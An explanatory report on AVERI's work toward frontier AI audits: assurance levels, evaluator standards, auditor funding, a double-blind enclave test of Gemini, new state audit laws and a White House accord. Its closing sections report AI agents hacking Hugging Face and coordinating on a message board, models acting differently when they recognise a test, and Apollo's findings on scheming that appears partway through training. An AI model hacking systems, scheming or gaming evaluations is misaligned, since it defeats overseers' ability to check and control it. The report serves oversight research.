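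Stolen weights would remain a problem even at AAL-4. Under the proposal, auditors at that level should detect a violation quickly, before it does significant harm. A company can stop a hidden training run once it is detected, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model, so preventing theft matters much more than detecting it.

AVERI's paper calls for all frontier AI to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and for the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. It counts the evaluation organisation METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledges that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. Because a company could advertise an AAL-1 result as though it had passed a much deeper inspection, the paper recommends that every report state its level.

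AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. An auditor at those levels has to know that nothing important is missing, which is hard when an employee can carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick. The information that would reassure the auditor is also often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, may eventually help because they let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but they still took too much computing to be practical at the scale of frontier AI.

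AVERI also suggests a lower-tech method of continuous monitoring, in which auditors work inside the company, as some bank and nuclear inspectors do. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in September 2026, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called it a recipe for "cultural capture", as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that auditors who shared an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. The same objection applies to AVERI's proposal. But Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them at a distance would not solve the problem.

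### Standards, and an auditor of auditors

The assurance levels describe how thorough an audit is, but they don't define what counts as safe enough. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators formed in December 2025, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on results, and covers matters such as access and limits on publication. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wanted a more demanding "gold standard" with enough detail to guide a real audit. In September 2026, Krywko still found no settled standard for a rigorous audit.

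AVERI also works on tools such as McGregor's BenchRisk, a method for scoring the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and report how reliable they are without publishing the questions.

Brundage and his co-authors also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To prevent capture, they suggest diverse funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing the board.

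Until such a body exists, AVERI expects to do some of this work through "soft pressure". This could be awkward if AVERI helps write the standards, conducts pilot audits and then judges other auditors' work.

### What would make companies agree

Brundage hoped that AI companies would have commercial reasons to accept audits before any law required them. Large business customers could demand an audit before buying a model. Insurers could require one before covering an AI company or a business that depends on its models. Investors might want to know about hidden risks, and a listed company that had neglected audits could face shareholder lawsuits if an accident hurt its share price.

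Each of these routes has gaps. A developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products, has few customers to satisfy. Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies, and the authors want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. They also think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the much less certain risks of developing frontier models.

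Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, beginning with health and defence, but that would miss developers who sell nothing to governments. Universal auditing probably needs a law, because the companies most inclined to cut corners are also the least likely to volunteer. Even with a legal mandate, existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few standards for its quality, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a poor policy.

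An audit also needs to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in November 2026 that outside testing alone would not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Under AVERI's proposal, the company's board would receive the full report with recommendations, and the public would get a summary. The auditor could not stop a release, so any pressure to act would have to come from customers, insurers or the state.

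### Who should pay the auditors

Funding is the least settled part of the launch paper. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised AVERI's blueprint but objected that it did not specify who would perform audits or on what basis. The article called for funding independent of the companies being audited.

Evaluators are currently funded by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and his co-authors recognise that if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, they may approve too much, even without meaning to. A rule that payment can't depend on the result doesn't fully solve this, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that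 a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that share.

"Frontier AI Auditing" lists several alternatives to having a company pay for its own audit. Insurers could pay, as could business customers in high-stakes sectors. A regulator could run a common fund, or an industry body could collect a levy from every company. The paper presents insurers as an attractive option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But it cites little evidence on how well any of these models works, and it recommends further research without choosing one, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026. The question needs an answer soon because the paper's rules for AAL-3 require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

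The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, in reply to proposals for governments to license private bodies to oversee AI developers. These include the "regulatory markets" of Hadfield, an adviser to AVERI. The paper argues that developers who pick their own auditors have a conflict of interest, whereas insurers would be risking their own capital. Insurers would therefore have a strong reason to want accurate information about losses they would have to cover, but less reason to care about a catastrophe too large for them to pay for, the kind of risk that most worries many supporters of audits.

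In August 2026, someone on X asked who had paid for AVERI's pilot evaluation of Google's Gemini. Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. For larger-scale auditing, he suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into weak standards and dependence on the companies' money, as he thought had happened in financial auditing.

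If a company paid for its audit but did not choose the auditor, it could not shop for a lenient one or reward one with repeat business. The obvious candidate to choose the auditor is the oversight body that Brundage and his co-authors had proposed in January. The company would still control what the auditor could see, unless a law or a standard contract set the terms of access in advance.

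## AVERI's first year: a test of Gemini, new audit laws and the White House accord

AVERI spent part of its first year exploring whether a company could let outsiders test its model without either side giving up its secrets. In July and August 2026 it tested one of Google's models without receiving a copy of it, using questions that Google could not read, at least in principle. AVERI also endorsed the bill that became the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Others took some of the year's biggest steps towards auditing. For example, six large companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

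### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators usually test a private model through the company's programming interface, so the company receives their questions in readable form. It may promise not to keep them, but if some leak into the training data for a later model, that model can score well because it has already seen them. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 models that other researchers had checked. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but the company would then have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

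On 27 August 2026, Google and AVERI announced a way around this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software; MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks; and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. They put the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Users can check this record, called an attestation, before they send anything. The cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to cheat users.

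That protects one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, announces who is richer and deletes everything. They confirm that the enclave is running that program, then enter their balances.

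This is harder with AI because the code may be secret too. Google does not want to show outsiders exactly how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. OpenMined's software therefore lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved operations. Adding two arrays of numbers, for example, is harmless because it cannot send data out of the enclave.

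The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side starts and pays for the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other advantage.
3. Both sides ask for the signed record and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to practise with.
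5. Both sides upload their real code and confidential material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

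Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the method in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts that they used public material, including GPT-2, the model whose cautious release Brundage had defended. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect a company's private model and an evaluator's private questions at the same time.

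### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of this design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. This gap is important because the list is one of the main safeguards against hidden code that copies the questions out of the enclave.

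Google also owned the machine, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. An enclave protects an evaluator from an untrustworthy cloud company, but in this test Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true of the design but too strong for the pilot, where AVERI still had to trust Google not to exploit the gaps. There is no evidence that Google exploited them. Even so, the pilot protected the prompts better than a contract would, because an employee can accidentally store prompts despite a promise not to, while getting them out of the enclave would probably take deliberate effort.

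Trask and colleagues do not describe a check that the weights in the enclave matched the ones Google serves to the public. An evaluator who cannot see the weights has to rely on the company for this or find some other proof. Otherwise, a company could submit a different model for testing, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

The partners published no score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safely Gemini answered. The model was not a demanding choice either. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for over a year. Trask and colleagues call it "frontier class", a generous label because AVERI's own definition of frontier AI excludes systems more than about a year behind the best.

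The partners' next technical goal is to extend the encryption across a whole cluster, because larger models need many chips. Trask and colleagues found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review rather than computing. They put the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as routine as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. Half of their report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and four list AVERI, so these are the participants' own conclusions.

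### Whether this made AVERI an auditor

In AVERI's terms, the pilot was a third-party evaluation, not a frontier AI audit. AVERI graded one model's answers but did not verify Google's wider safety claims or examine the company's security and decisions, so the pilot fell short of even an AAL-1 audit. It still fit Brundage's plan to show what is possible and leave the regular work to others. The Singapore institute used the same method soon afterwards, which is a small sign that others can do that work.

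AVERI took no payment for the work, though Google DeepMind supplies it with API credits. AVERI's representatives had also sat on the MLCommons working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards and what counts as a violation, so AVERI helped write the standard and then graded a company's model against it. This is acceptable in an unpaid pilot meant to test a method, but it would need more justification if AVERI ran such tests regularly and companies began to advertise the results.

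### Illinois requires audits, and California registers auditors

In AVERI's account of the pilot, Carly Tryens argued that new rules call for auditors to protect secrets but give little guidance on how. She wanted policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep, secure access, now that there was a working "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

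On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which AVERI had endorsed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit. Most of the Act's other provisions take effect a year earlier, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

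The audit is narrower than AVERI's proposal. Companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor then checks whether the company is following its own plan. The law firm Akerman compared the Act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

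NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois legislators in May that even this requirement was impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. It also objected to penalties of up to $3 million and to vague terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

NetChoice was right that the profession barely existed, but the law's narrow scope makes compliance easier because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an industry-wide definition of safety. Companies also have almost 18 months from the signing until the requirement takes effect. The $3 million penalty is modest, at 0.6% of revenue for a company at the threshold and less for a larger one. By AVERI's January estimates, the penalty is several times the price of an AAL-1 audit but might not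 cover a year at AAL-3, so it gives companies a reason to buy a basic audit but little reason to buy a deep one.

The bill, which AVERI endorsed, passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, so it probably did not depend on AVERI or any other single supporter.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that deal mainly with auditors. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry would partly address NetChoice's complaint, because companies could find auditors who had met some published requirements. AVERI has no known role in either bill.

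AVERI was meanwhile hiring for this kind of work. Patricia Paskov, whom Brundage had not named among his colleagues at the launch, became its Director of Standards. She is also an adjunct researcher at RAND and led a section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. She and Brundage offered to supervise fellows at MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists possible projects on auditors' access and conflicts of interest, the future of the AI Evaluator Forum, and a body, like the one in AVERI's launch paper, to oversee auditors. Offering this last project to fellows suggests that the oversight body was still at an early stage.

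### The White House accord

AI companies were also calling for outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies. On 29 September the White House released a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

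The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

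This is closer to universal auditing of the leading companies than Brundage could have expected in January, and it came sooner than the Illinois requirement. But a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet its terms with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers. She is still right about the gap, which AVERI's assurance levels and the forum's AEF-1 standard could help to fill if the companies used them.

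The accord also leaves each company to decide how to respond to its audit. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information for others to act on but do not ensure accountability. Under the accord, the company's own staff would act on that information, overseen by a committee of its own board. The administration could put political pressure on a company that ignored its auditor, but breaching the accord would not be illegal.

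AVERI has no known role in the accord. Its launch paper had emphasised other routes to auditing. The accord is voluntary, so the companies could abandon it more easily than a legal duty.

### Problems for the first auditors

Auditors who visit companies instead of being based there could reduce the risk of capture that critics of Amodei's proposal described to Krywko. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three investigators working with METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI in advance excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A short visit protects investigators from becoming loyal to the company's staff, but it does not give them the right to examine whatever they want. Auditors who rotate regularly and have a legal right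 of access would be better placed than either Amodei's resident auditors or METR's visitors. Double-blind tests would also help because the graders need not work among the company's staff, though such tests cannot replace interviews.

The same investigation shows how much work auditing can involve. Hall and Thompson (2026) describe in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* how METR's small team used AI to read the transcripts and about 1.2 million file fragments. The team spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, which would use most or all of AVERI's estimated budget for a whole AAL-1 audit. It also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limits, so the company under investigation controlled how fast the investigators could work. The team still had to question whether the AI was reporting truthfully on the other AI's behaviour.

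AI tools may therefore ease the shortage of qualified people, but someone has to check the tools. Existing firms could supply some of the staff, as Brundage expected. Desai notes that accountants and security assessors know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand models, and that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, the insurer that donated to AVERI, have begun to combine the two by pairing a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This seems a reasonable way to build a profession by 2028, but it is much less reassuring for companies that set the December deadline and then had four weeks to hire an auditor.

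Redaction is another difficulty, because the public sees only part of what an auditor finds. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing test questions would ruin them, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But a company can use confidentiality to hide a bad result. The best protection is for the auditor to write the public summary and state what it left out and why. Desai similarly wants reports to be clear about their scope, limits and important findings. AVERI and Google could have disclosed more, such as an overall score for Gemini, without revealing any of the questions.

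Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued in July 2026 that tests of a finished model can miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo expects warning signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, its training data and what the developer did about any warning signs.

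Apollo has some early evidence that these versions can differ greatly. It studied an OpenAI training run that included no safety training and taught the models that their grader and their developer wanted different things. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The scenario was artificial, so the result does not show that released models scheme, but it shows what an auditor might miss by testing only the final version.

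Such assessments would run alongside training without delaying a release. They would need much more access than Google gave AVERI, though samples of training logs are already part of an AAL-2 audit. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies they need it. But it doubts companies will buy these assessments as help with debugging, because developers have the least reason to investigate the cases that most need an outsider. If Apollo is right, a voluntary promise to hire an auditor is unlikely to give outsiders access to the training runs where they could learn the most.
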